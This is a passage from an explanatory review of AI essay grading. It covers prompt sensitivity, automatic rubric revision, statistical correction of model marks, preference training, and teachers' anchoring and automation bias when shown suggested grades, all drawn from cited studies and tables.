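| The rubric only | GPT-4o +1.2, GPT-5.1 −3.6 | 2.9 and 3.5 points |
| The rubric, with all essays in one chat | GPT-4o +7.1, GPT-5.1 +7.3 | 5.3 and 5.8 points |
| The rubric, plus human marks or marks with feedback | between about +2 and +5 | 4.0 to 4.7 points |

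The human marks brought the models' averages closer to the human average than when the models graded the essays in one chat without feedback. But GPT-4o came closest to the human average with the rubric alone, and both models also spread their marks more widely that way. Across all conditions, an essay that humans marked one point higher received only 0.038 points more from the models. The models would likely give about 66 to an essay that humans marked 50, and about 67 to one they marked 80.

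Unreliable human marks may explain some of this. A single academic marked each essay, and different academics marked different essays, so the models were not learning one person's standard. But unreliable marks can't explain so flat a line on their own. If half the variation in the human marks had been noise, a grader who tracked the essays' real quality would still have given about half a point more for each extra human point.

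A Cardiff University press statement, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), quotes Kay as saying that models could not match human marking "even with extensive training of the LLM". The journal article adds the qualification "within a single chat". The training consisted entirely of text in a conversation and did not change the models' weights. The result is evidence against one way of teaching a model, tested on long essays with two versions of ChatGPT. Other methods were not tested.

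### Why a prompt that works in one place may fail in another

A teacher might hope to avoid this trial and error by copying a prompt that worked elsewhere. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested that hope on 153 psychology essays from three UK universities. They varied three features of the prompt:

- how much of the rubric it contained (none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or all of it)
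- what it said about the distribution of marks (nothing, the usual shares of each grade, or those shares plus a warning that models bunch their marks in the middle)
- how the model should reach its mark (directly, by first judging three aspects of the essay, or by first choosing a grade band).

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash graded every essay with each of the 27 resulting prompts. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage marks.

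| University | Most accurate combination | Its error | Error from giving every essay the average mark | Error of the least accurate combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, shares and warning, direct | 5.84 | 6.95 | 10.94 |
| B | GPT, full rubric, no distribution, grade band first | 9.74 | 11.44 | 13.89 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric, shares and warning, direct | 6.40 | 7.02 | 10.19 |

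At every university, the worst combination did worse than giving every essay the average mark. Gemini did best with the full rubric at university A and with no rubric at university C. The amount of rubric accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's error between prompts, while the largest influence on GPT's error was how it had to reach its mark, which accounted for 35%.

These figures overstate what a better prompt can do. The best and worst combinations at each university used different models, so part of the gap between them comes from the model. Corsi and colleagues also chose the best combination using the same essays on which they report its error, which makes the error look smaller. They set aside another 611 essays to test the chosen prompts on unseen work. Even with this advantage, the best combinations were only 0.6 to 1.7 points better than giving every essay the average mark.

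A related study with some of the same researchers suggests why it can be hard to change a model's grading standard. The University of Cambridge reports that when different models graded 761 psychology essays, their marks were much closer to each other than to the human markers' marks, and each model gave the same or similar marks when it graded an essay again. The models seem to share a default standard that a teacher's instructions have to overcome.

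An instruction to grade strictly can also have different effects on different exams. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, put a short "strict grader" passage at the start of the prompt. On their first computer-science exam, it pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models to an average error of 8 marks or more, and three of those stopped grading altogether. They traced these failures to two sentences about withholding credit. On a second exam, from a machine learning course with 1,038 students, the same passage made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate, and those seven had been too generous without it. A teacher who tells a model to be stricter is therefore correcting that model's generosity on a particular kind of work, and the same instruction can add errors where the model wasn't too generous.

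### Rules written from the model's mistakes

A teacher can supply marked answers and let a program extend the rubric, rather than rewriting the prompt by hand. Chu, Li and colleagues present their program, GradeOpt, in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*. GPT-4o plays three roles in it. As grader, it marks a batch of answers that humans have already marked. As "reflector", it reads the answers it got wrong and proposes reasons for the errors. As "refiner", it turns those reasons into extra rules below the human-written rubric, which stays unchanged. The program tests several versions of the rules on a separate set of marked answers, keeps the best ones and repeats the process. It stops early if two consecutive attempts bring no improvement, because further rules might fit only the peculiarities of the training answers.

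They tested it partly on mathematics teachers' written answers about how pupils think. One question asked what a pupil understood about the lengths of shadows and the heights of objects. The program added a rule to award one point for any accurate mention of the proportional relationship, even without a detailed analysis. The original rubric was unclear about such answers.

Marked answers show the program where the model disagreed with the experts, but not what the experts had in mind. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) extends GradeOpt into GradeHITL, in which the model writes questions about unclear terms or about how fully an answer must meet a criterion. The program ranks questions about the grades given with the least confidence first, and a grading expert answers the top ones. The program then discards any question and answer that led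 to wrong grades on a validation set, and uses the rest to revise the rules.

On six questions from the same research on mathematics teachers, the average kappa was 0.37 with a plain prompt, 0.60 with GradeOpt and 0.67 with GradeHITL. The researchers calculated these figures on the 20% of answers they had kept out of the revision, so they are better evidence of learning than Farzi's. The further gain from asking questions is small. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly seven of about 275 test answers, and on one of the six questions the quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.75. A language model also answered the questions the expert did not reach, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the expert's explanations.

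The filter keeps an explanation if it helps the model reproduce the recorded marks. If a teacher states a sound principle but has applied it inconsistently, the program may therefore discard the principle and keep a rule that fits the inconsistent marks.

### Correcting the marks afterwards

A school can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the model's marks with a formula fitted to past work. The simplest useful version is a straight line:

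corrected mark = intercept + slope × model's mark

Suppose teachers gave an average of 7 to answers the model had marked 6, and an average of 13 to answers it had marked 14. The line through these points has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 2.5, so it raises low marks and lowers high ones. For example, it turns the model's 12 into an 11.5.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) compared ChatGPT (o4-mini-high) with two instructors who had independently marked the same 930 written answers, each out of 15 points. They fitted a separate line for each of three university courses to adjust ChatGPT's marks, using 70% of the answers, and tested the lines unchanged on the other 30%. The average error against the mean of the two instructors' marks fell by a quarter, from 1.624 to 1.215 points, but the intraclass correlation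 barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.782.

Both results follow from the correction being a line with a positive slope, which can remove general harshness or excessive spread but never changes the order of two students in the same course. Adding or subtracting a constant for each course reduced the average error only to 1.591, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the spread.

The correction helped less where a mark decides a grade. The model and the instructors placed 76% of the test answers on the same side of a grade boundary set at 12 points, up from 68%. Among answers within 1.5 points of the boundary, agreement rose from 61% to only 69%. Kim and colleagues recommend that a person decide these cases.

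### Training on teachers' preferences

The remaining method changes the model itself. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model's weights on choices between two texts. The training data contain a preferred and a rejected response to the same piece of work. A program compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model and calculates a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P₁/R₁) − log(P₂/R₂)])

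P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the preferred and the rejected response. R₁ and R₂ are the frozen copy's probabilities for the same two responses. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39. With β at 0.5, σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, because with a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities lowers the loss by the same amount.

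Each pair records which response the teacher preferred, but not by how much or why. From thousands of pairs, the model can still learn patterns that no one has put into words, such as how blunt the comments in a course usually are.

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech used this method in two offerings of a Stanford probability course with about 300 students each (*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, 2025). For every student answer, a teaching assistant saw one comment from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that the researchers were training. The assistant could choose one, edit one or write a new comment. Choosing a comment produced one training pair, while editing or writing one produced two, because the program treated the assistant's version as preferable to both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers trained the small model on an average of 1,408 pairs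 and used the new version for the next assignment.

They then ran a blind test with ten current or former members of the course staff, using student answers that the small model had not seen. The staff preferred the small model's comments in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%. A version trained only to imitate the course's past comments scored about the same as GPT-4o for insight, 2.82 against 2.79 on a five-point scale, while the preference-trained version scored 3.13. Because the test was blind, this is good evidence that a small model can learn what a group of teachers likes.

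In the classroom, assistants still wrote their own comments for 71%, 49%, 69% and 59% of answers in the four rounds without technical faults. The assignments changed each round and only one assistant graded each problem, so these figures cannot show whether the model improved over time. More importantly for grading, Woodrow and colleagues trained the model only on comments, and the assistants set the marks separately. The same method could use a 19 with its reasons as the preferred response and a 24 with its reasons as the rejected one, but the experiment did not test whether this would make the model mark new work more like the teacher.

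### What remains when the model changes

Providers update and withdraw models, often during a school year, and each method then leaves the school with something different.

| Method | What the school has stored | What happens with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | The teacher's rules in words | The text carries over, but the new model may apply it more strictly or loosely |
| Worked examples | Marked work with reasons | The examples carry over, but the new model may draw other lessons from them |
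| Automatic rubric revision | Extra rules and the expert's answers | The answers remain useful, but some rules may correct mistakes that the new model doesn't make |
| Statistical correction | An intercept and a slope for each course | The numbers describe the old model's errors, so the school has to fit them again |
| Preference training | Changed weights and the teachers' choices | The weights don't transfer, but the choices can help to train another model |

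Kay and colleagues found that, with the same prompt and rubric, GPT-4o's average mark was 1.2 points above the human average and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 points below it. If a school had learned to subtract 1.2 points from GPT-4o's marks and kept doing so with GPT-5.1, its average would have been 4.8 points below the human average. A school can postpone this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider can change it, but it then misses the improvements in newer models.

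A set of student work with the teacher's independent marks is the most durable record a school can keep, because the school can use it to refit a correction, revise the rules or check an old prompt whenever the model changes. A record of only the teacher's overrides is less useful, because those marks may partly reflect what the old model suggested.

### Learning a standard or one teacher's habits

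A model can match a teacher's past marks without learning the teacher's standard. Suppose a teacher lowers the model's marks on four stories because their plots go nowhere, and all four happen to open with dialogue. A program looking for a pattern in the corrections could write a rule against opening with dialogue. The rule would reproduce all four corrections but penalise good stories in the next batch that open with dialogue. This is overfitting, which means learning features of the training examples that do not hold for new cases. The risk grows with fewer examples and more attempts at revision, since one of many attempts will fit the old marks well by luck.

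Chu and colleagues tested learned rules on a new population, which few studies have done. They used pilot answers to develop rules for two questions, then applied the rules to more than 1,300 answers per question from new teachers across the United States. The table gives kappa with the human graders.

| | Original rubric | With learned rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, pilot test answers | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
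| Question 1, national answers | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Question 2, pilot test answers | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Question 2, national answers | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The rules still helped, but much less than before. On question 1, agreement under the original rubric fell almost as much, so the rules did not cause most of the fall. On question 2, agreement held steady under the original rubric and fell only under the learned rules, which looks more like overfitting. The program had not seen the pilot test answers while it wrote the rules, so memorised answers cannot be the reason. The rules may have suited the way the pilot group wrote. Chance may also have contributed, since each pilot test set had only about 50 answers. After the program revised its rules using 100 newly marked national answers, kappa on question 1 rose from 0.52 to 0.64.

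A teacher's stable habits pose a different problem. If a teacher always marks poor spelling more harshly than the rubric allows, a model that learns the teacher's standard will learn this fault too, and will match the teacher on new work. Only independent grades from another qualified marker, or a closer reading of the rubric, can expose the fault.

Copying one teacher too closely can reduce agreement with everyone else. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65, a model that copied the first examiner's marks exactly, including the mistakes, would also correlate with the second at 0.65, while a marker free of personal errors would reach about 0.81. In Kim and colleagues' courses, the uncorrected model already agreed more with one instructor than with the other, with intraclass correlations of 0.767 and 0.700. Fitting the correction to the average of both instructors was a sensible precaution,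 because averaging cancels some of each person's quirks.

To find out whether a model has learned a teacher's standard, the school needs to compare the model's grades with the teacher's independent grades on scripts that were not used to teach the model. The comparison assumes that the teacher's criteria have not changed since the corrections.

The held-out tests of rubric revision and statistical correction meet these conditions, but they used marks that two or more graders had settled or averaged. No study described here followed one classroom teacher's independent grades on fresh work through several rounds of correction. A school that wants to do this needs new scripts for every round. Once a teacher has revised the prompt in response to the model's errors on a test set, those scripts have become training material, so better agreement on them is no longer evidence that the model has learned.

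## Anchoring, automation bias and justified reliance on a suggested grade

A teacher can move towards a model's grade just by seeing it, while a model moves towards a teacher only when someone builds the teacher's corrections into the grading process. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 8 out of 10, then sees the model's suggestion of 5 and settles on 7. The teacher has moved a third of the way to the suggestion, so the weight on advice is 0.33, which measures the size of the move but doesn't explain the reason for it.

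### Three ways to get from 8 to 7

In anchoring, seeing a number moves the teacher's own grade toward it. A teacher who sees a suggested grade of 5 may think of the essay's faults more easily than its strengths, and so give a lower grade than they otherwise would. An anchored teacher would grade lower even if the 5 had been chosen at random.

Automation bias is accepting output with too little checking because a machine produced it. Here the teacher assumes the software has caught something and doesn't reread the essay to find out what. If a colleague had suggested the 5, the teacher would have looked harder and stayed closer to 8. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. People in aviation and monitoring tasks also miss problems that an automated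 system fails to flag. A teacher who overlooks a copied paragraph because the model's comment didn't mention it makes the same mistake.

Reliance on a suggested grade is justified when the teacher moves toward it as far as its accuracy warrants. In this case the teacher knows from earlier essays how far off each grader tends to be, and 7 is a sensible compromise.

All of these are deference, because the teacher changed the grade without finding anything new in the essay. If the teacher had found a real fault on rereading, the recorded grades would still be 8, 5 and 7.

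The explanations differ in what the teacher would do if the circumstances changed. The table lists them separately, but more than one may apply to a real teacher.

| Change | Anchoring | Automation bias | Justified reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher learns that the 5 is a random number | Still moves | Stays at 8 | Stays at 8 |
| An equally accurate colleague suggests the 5 | Moves as far | Moves less | Moves as far |
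| The teacher learns that the model is often wrong | Moves as far | Moves less, but still too far | Moves less, by the right amount |

When a teacher moves toward a suggested grade on one essay, researchers can't tell whether the reason is anchoring, automation bias or justified reliance. They have to compare many such moves under different conditions, and they need to know how far a well-informed teacher would have moved.

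### How far a teacher should move

Suppose the teacher's first grade is the essay's true quality plus an error, and the model's grade is the same quality plus an error of its own. Neither grader is harsh or generous on average, and the two graders' errors are unrelated. Let Vₜ be the variance of the teacher's errors, which is their average squared size, and Vₘ the variance of the model's. If the teacher gives the suggestion a weight of w, the final grade has an error variance of

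(1 − w)² × Vₜ + w² × Vₘ

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

justified weight = Vₜ / (Vₜ + Vₘ)

The justified weight is the teacher's share of the total error variance, so less accurate teachers should move further. Equally accurate graders should meet halfway, at 6.5 in this case. The table sets the teacher's error variance at 1 and varies the model's.

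| Model's error variance | Justified weight | Justified final grade | Error variance at the justified weight | Error variance at a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 7.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 7.7 | 0.90 | 1.44 |

Settling on 7 is right if the model's error variance is twice the teacher's. If the two are equally accurate, the teacher has relied on the model too little. If the model's error variance is five times the teacher's, moving a third of the way is no better on average than ignoring the suggestion, and moving further is worse. Moving reduces the average squared error as long as the weight given to the model's grade is less than twice the justified weight. An anchored teacher can therefore give better grades than one who ignores the model, even without a good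 reason for moving.

Exam research shows that two imperfect markers can gain reliability by pooling their marks. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, describe a trial in which four teachers marked biology essays from 290 scripts. Single teachers' marks correlated at 0.64, while the sums of two teachers' marks correlated with other markers' sums at an average of 0.84.

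Real graders often break the formula's assumptions. If the model is known to mark two points low on average, the teacher should first read its 5 as a 7 and then apply the weight. Shared errors matter more, because they are harder to notice. If C is the covariance of the two graders' errors, which measures how far they go wrong together, the formula becomes

justified weight = (Vₜ − C) / (Vₜ + Vₘ − 2C)

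If the teacher's errors have a variance of 1 and the model's have a variance of 2, the justified weight on the model's grade is 0.33 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.18 when their correlation is 0.5. If both graders overrate long essays, for example, the model's grade for a long essay does little to correct the teacher's.

Few teachers know these variances, but comparisons with examiners give a rough idea. In Fox and colleagues' study of GCSE English, agreement was 0.65 between examiners and 0.75 between examiners and the best model. If those coefficients were correlations and all errors were independent, an examiner's error variance would be about 0.54 times the variance in quality, and the model's about 0.16 times. The justified weight on the model's grade would then be 0.78. This is only an illustration, because "quality" here means whatever the examiners have in common, including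 any shared faults, but it shows that a large move towards a model's grade is not in itself a sign of bias.

People may also misjudge how much a prediction adds to what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. The second mistake would normally lead to too much weight, so it partly offset the first.

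### A number that carries no information

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced anchoring to a wide audience in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants, but had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

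A 55-point difference between the anchors produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, which is a pull of 0.36. The justified weight was zero, because the number on the wheel carried no information about the United Nations. The teacher who went from 8 to 7 moved by about the same share, so a weight of that size doesn't show that the suggestion was useful to the teacher.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are shown, move away from it, and stop too soon. Their participants probably knew little about the question, whereas a teacher who has just read an essay knows a lot about it, so the figure of 0.36 should not be applied to grading.

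### Second examiners who can see the first mark

Exam boards faced this problem long before language models, because they had to decide whether a second examiner should see the first one's mark. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of 200 scripts from the GCE, a national school exam. Murphy had removed the original marks and comments from half of the scripts. The original marks and the two examiners' marks agreed considerably less on those scripts than on the other half.

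Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, later measured the difference in more detail, using 200 GCSE scripts in Classical Greek, marked out of 60, and 200 in English, marked out of 40. Two different senior or experienced examiners re-marked each script, one with the original marks and comments hidden and the other with them visible. If the old and new marks differed by more than 10% of the available marks, a principal examiner settled the final mark.

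| Comparison with the original mark | Greek, hidden | Greek, visible | English, hidden | English, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference, in marks | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Exact agreement | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Scripts sent to the principal examiner | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

Seeing the original mark reduced the average difference by about two thirds in both subjects. If the examiners moved a fixed share of the way toward the original mark, that share was about 0.67, more than the 0.5 that would suit two equally accurate markers. In English, their average mark was also lower when the originals were visible, at 22.7 compared with 25.3 when they were hidden. The original average was 22.1.

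Vidal Rodeiro suggests that examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier mark, or that the earlier comments may help them see features they would otherwise have missed. The examiners marked five or six scripts an hour in both conditions, which is some evidence that they did not simply copy the earlier marks.

A third set of marks in the same study helps to show whether the influence was harmful. Less experienced examiners had also marked all the English scripts without seeing any earlier mark. Their marks correlated at 0.70 with the original marks, at 0.68 with those of the senior examiners who worked independently, and at 0.74 with those of the senior examiners who saw the original marks. A plain average of the original mark and the senior examiner's independent mark would have done about as well, assuming that both sets are equally spread:

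(0.695 + 0.679) / √(2 + 2 × 0.659) = 0.75

Seeing the first mark therefore seems to have made the second slightly more accurate, much as averaging would have. But the second mark was no longer an independent check, so the correlation of 0.93 overstates how closely two examiners would agree if each marked alone.

*Examiners annotations practice and purpose* cites the psychologist Donald Laming's proposal that earlier marks sway examiners when the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. Vidal Rodeiro's results fit this only partly. Examiners came 3.8 marks closer to the original mark in English, where the mark scheme left more to judgement, and only 1.3 marks closer in Greek. But they closed the same share of the gap in both subjects, so the shift was larger in English because there was more disagreement to remove.

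The assessment researcher Michael Cresswell, whose 1985 classification Meadows and Billington summarise, thought second marking should ideally be done without knowledge of the first mark. British exam boards tried double marking in the 1960s and 1970s, but the practice had disappeared by 2005, partly because they could barely find enough examiners to mark each script once. A language model removes that shortage, so a second mark for every script is now practical, but schools still have to decide who should see it.

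None of these second examiners was responding to a machine, so automation bias cannot explain how far their grades moved. To detect automation bias, researchers have to show people the same number and change only whether they say it came from a person or a machine.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report a randomised experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one student exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The experiment also varied the student's work but kept the mark at 5.

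The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. In the harsh case the student had four parts right and deserved an 8, so the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient case the student had one part right and deserved a 2, so the 5 was three points too high. Teachers then entered the grade they thought fair, and the researchers measured how far it was from the 8 or the 2.

| | Harsh case, fair mark 8 | Lenient case, fair mark 2 |
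|---|---|---|
| Number of teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average distance from the fair mark, AI label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Estimated effect of the AI label, with controls | +0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% interval | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.685 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.300 points, or 22% of the 1.384 points under the colleague's label. This estimate adjusts for subject, county and teachers' characteristics. Adjusting only for subject and county gives 0.264 points, and the unadjusted difference between the two averages in the table is 0.200 points, or 14%. Labels were assigned at random, so either approach is legitimate, though the adjusted estimate is usually more precise. A cautious reading is that the label had a real effect of between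 a tenth and half a point on a ten-point scale.

When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh case, in either direction. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two cases. This is better evidence than the lenient result alone that the effect depends on whether the mark is too harsh or too lenient, but it doesn't establish that the label has no effect on lenient marks.

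When an AI's mark was too lenient, the difference between the two labels disappeared, but teachers still finished an average of 1.81 points from the fair mark, further away than the 1.58 points in the harsh case. These averages don't support another claim by Goulas and colleagues, that teachers fully closed the gap when the AI was too lenient.

#### What the experiment isolates

Because all 1,339 teachers saw the suggested mark of 5, the experiment can show how much the AI label added to the mark's influence, but not how strong that influence was without the label. Teachers who saw the harsh mark under a colleague's name finished 1.384 points from the fair mark, nearly half of the three-point error. Some of that distance may be due to anchoring, some to respect for a colleague, and some to reasons unrelated to the 5. For instance, a teacher might give a 7 without any suggestion because the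 one wrong part seemed the most important. In the lenient case, teachers who like to reward effort might give a 3 or a 4 to a student with one right answer out of five.

The paper states that teachers "anchor strongly" on the suggested mark, citing a cluster of grades at the "benchmark grade". Elsewhere it uses that term for the fair mark, which teachers who ignored the suggestion would also give. A group that graded the same exercise without seeing the suggested 5 would have shown whether the suggestion caused the cluster. The teachers did grade a sample exercise beforehand, but the researchers used that grade to measure each teacher's general leniency.

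Kapetanovic and colleagues included such a baseline in their experiment on language models. In one condition, they told the model only that a text was a revision, and in another they added a random earlier score. But the condition with the score also included an attempt number, so the difference between the two conditions isn't purely the effect of the score.

The Greek experiment comes closer to isolating automation bias. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting from the list of right and wrong parts, so they had little error for the suggestion to correct, and its justified weight was close to zero. Automation bias here means giving the suggested 5 more weight because an AI had supposedly produced it, and its estimated size is a tenth of the three-point error. Teachers have no such list in real grading, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty, time pressure and fatigue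 could make them either more dependent on AI suggestions or more sceptical of them.

#### Why the label mattered

The proposed explanation is that teachers see a strict AI grader as competent. After grading, they rated the ability, fairness, intentions, reasoning and responsibility of whoever had given the 5. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect each perception explained. In the harsh case, they attributed 73% to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. They calculated each share separately, so the two overlap.

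This part of the study is weak. A teacher who left a harsh mark nearly unchanged might have justified that decision afterwards by rating the grader as able. Goulas and colleagues accept that the ratings are only suggestive for this kind of reason. They also explain the harsh case by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability, which contradicts their report elsewhere that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases.

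The label effect was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, and close to zero in each of the opposite groups. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a statement from one researcher's university, presents this as evidence that younger and technologically confident teachers are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the intervals for some of the groups overlap, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

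General scepticism about AI did not protect the teachers from being influenced by the suggested grade. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average belief that it could grade fairly was almost zero.

Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered an experiment with 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. They planned to measure how close teachers' grades came to the first grader's mark. The published version has four groups and instead measures distance from the fair mark. For grades between the two marks, moving closer to the first grader's mark means moving equally far from the fair mark, so the change of measure matters little. Testing two cases gave two chances of finding an effect, but the p-value of 0.003 is still significant when doubled to allow for that.

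### When people reject good advice

A teacher can also go wrong by relying on a model too little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied both too much and too little reliance, and included a condition in which people saw no AI advice. In a task similar to grading, participants read a tutor's praise of a student and judged whether it was effective, for example because it credited the student's effort instead of offering a bare "good job". Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the right answers.

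Of the 95 participants, 47 were trained tutors and 48 were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Every participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers chose the responses so that the AI verdict was right for 16 of the 20. They counted a participant's wrong judgment as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right.

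| What participants saw | Tutors: correct | Others: correct | Tutors: wrong when AI was wrong | Others: wrong when AI was wrong | Tutors: wrong when AI was right | Others: wrong when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
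| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

AI advice helped a little overall, but neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by copying every AI verdict. The tutors gained less. When shown only the AI's verdict, they were wrong on 20.6% of the responses that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 13.4% for the other group. Their caution also meant they were misled less often when the AI was wrong.

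Working alone, the tutors were wrong on a quarter of the 16 responses that the AI got right and correct on just under half of the four that it got wrong. Where their verdicts differed from the AI's, the AI would therefore have been right about two times in three. Tutors with no special reason to trust their own view of a particular response would have done better to follow the AI's verdict than to treat it with caution.

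The same condition shows that the AI did not cause all the over-reliance. On the four responses that the AI misjudged, 51.6% of the tutors' answers were wrong even without AI. The verdict alone raised that rate to 66.0%, and only this increase of 14 points is attributable to the advice. These responses were hard for everyone, and shared errors like these lower the justified weight.

Written reasons made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Among the tutors, adding reasons to the verdict lowered the error rate by 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 9 when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, that is a gain of about two points in accuracy, though across both groups the effect of explanations on accuracy was not statistically significant. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the reasons would reduce their accuracy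 if the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. A fluent comment beside a suggested grade may therefore persuade teachers without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Tutors also took longer with written reasons, spending about 10 seconds on each response compared with about 6 for the verdict alone.

This may not have been a study of expertise. The tutors were 22 years old on average, compared with 39 for the others, and were no more accurate than the others without AI. Their training seems to have made them more willing to overrule the AI without making them better at the task. An experienced examiner might have better grounds for overruling a model.

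The labels "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" also depend on how each case turned out. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) similarly describes the ideal as accepting correct AI output and rejecting incorrect output. No one can meet that standard on every script. A teacher who gives an accurate model justified weight will sometimes move away from the right grade, and one such mistake is not evidence of bias.

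### Novices and experts in a 2024 essay study

An earlier experiment used real grades and recorded them before the graders saw any suggestion. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, asked ten student teachers with no grading experience and five experienced English teachers to score 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. The graders then saw the scores, confidence levels and explanations from a system built on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and could revise their own scores. The table shows agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, with the scores that experienced teachers had previously given the essays.

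| | Alone | After seeing the system's output |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| Experts | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| The system | 0.730 | – |

The novices improved significantly (p < 0.01). Xiao and colleagues conclude that the system raised them to the level of the experts, because assisted novices and unassisted experts did not differ significantly. With only 15 graders, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The assisted novices also matched the exam scores less closely than the system did. They would have done better by adopting its grades, so by this measure they relied on it too little.

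The experts' final agreement was higher than both their own earlier agreement and the system's, as the formula predicts when two graders make partly independent errors. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it could be due to chance. Their scores also moved closer together, but this would happen in any group whose members all moved towards the same suggestion.

Deference probably improved the novices' grading here, at least by the exam's standard. The researchers had trained the system on other essays scored by experienced teachers, so its suggestions gave the novices information about a standard they hadn't yet learned. But no group graded the essays a second time without suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The system is also from an earlier generation. GPT-4 did worse than the small trained model on these essays, even with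 a rubric and sample essays, whereas the best current models can match examiners on some tasks without special training.

The order of events in Xiao and colleagues' experiment may have limited how much the graders deferred to the model. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when they saw a language model's explanation first. If teachers respond similarly, they would defer more in a workflow where the model grades first than the graders did in the experiment.

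### Trials that include teachers without AI

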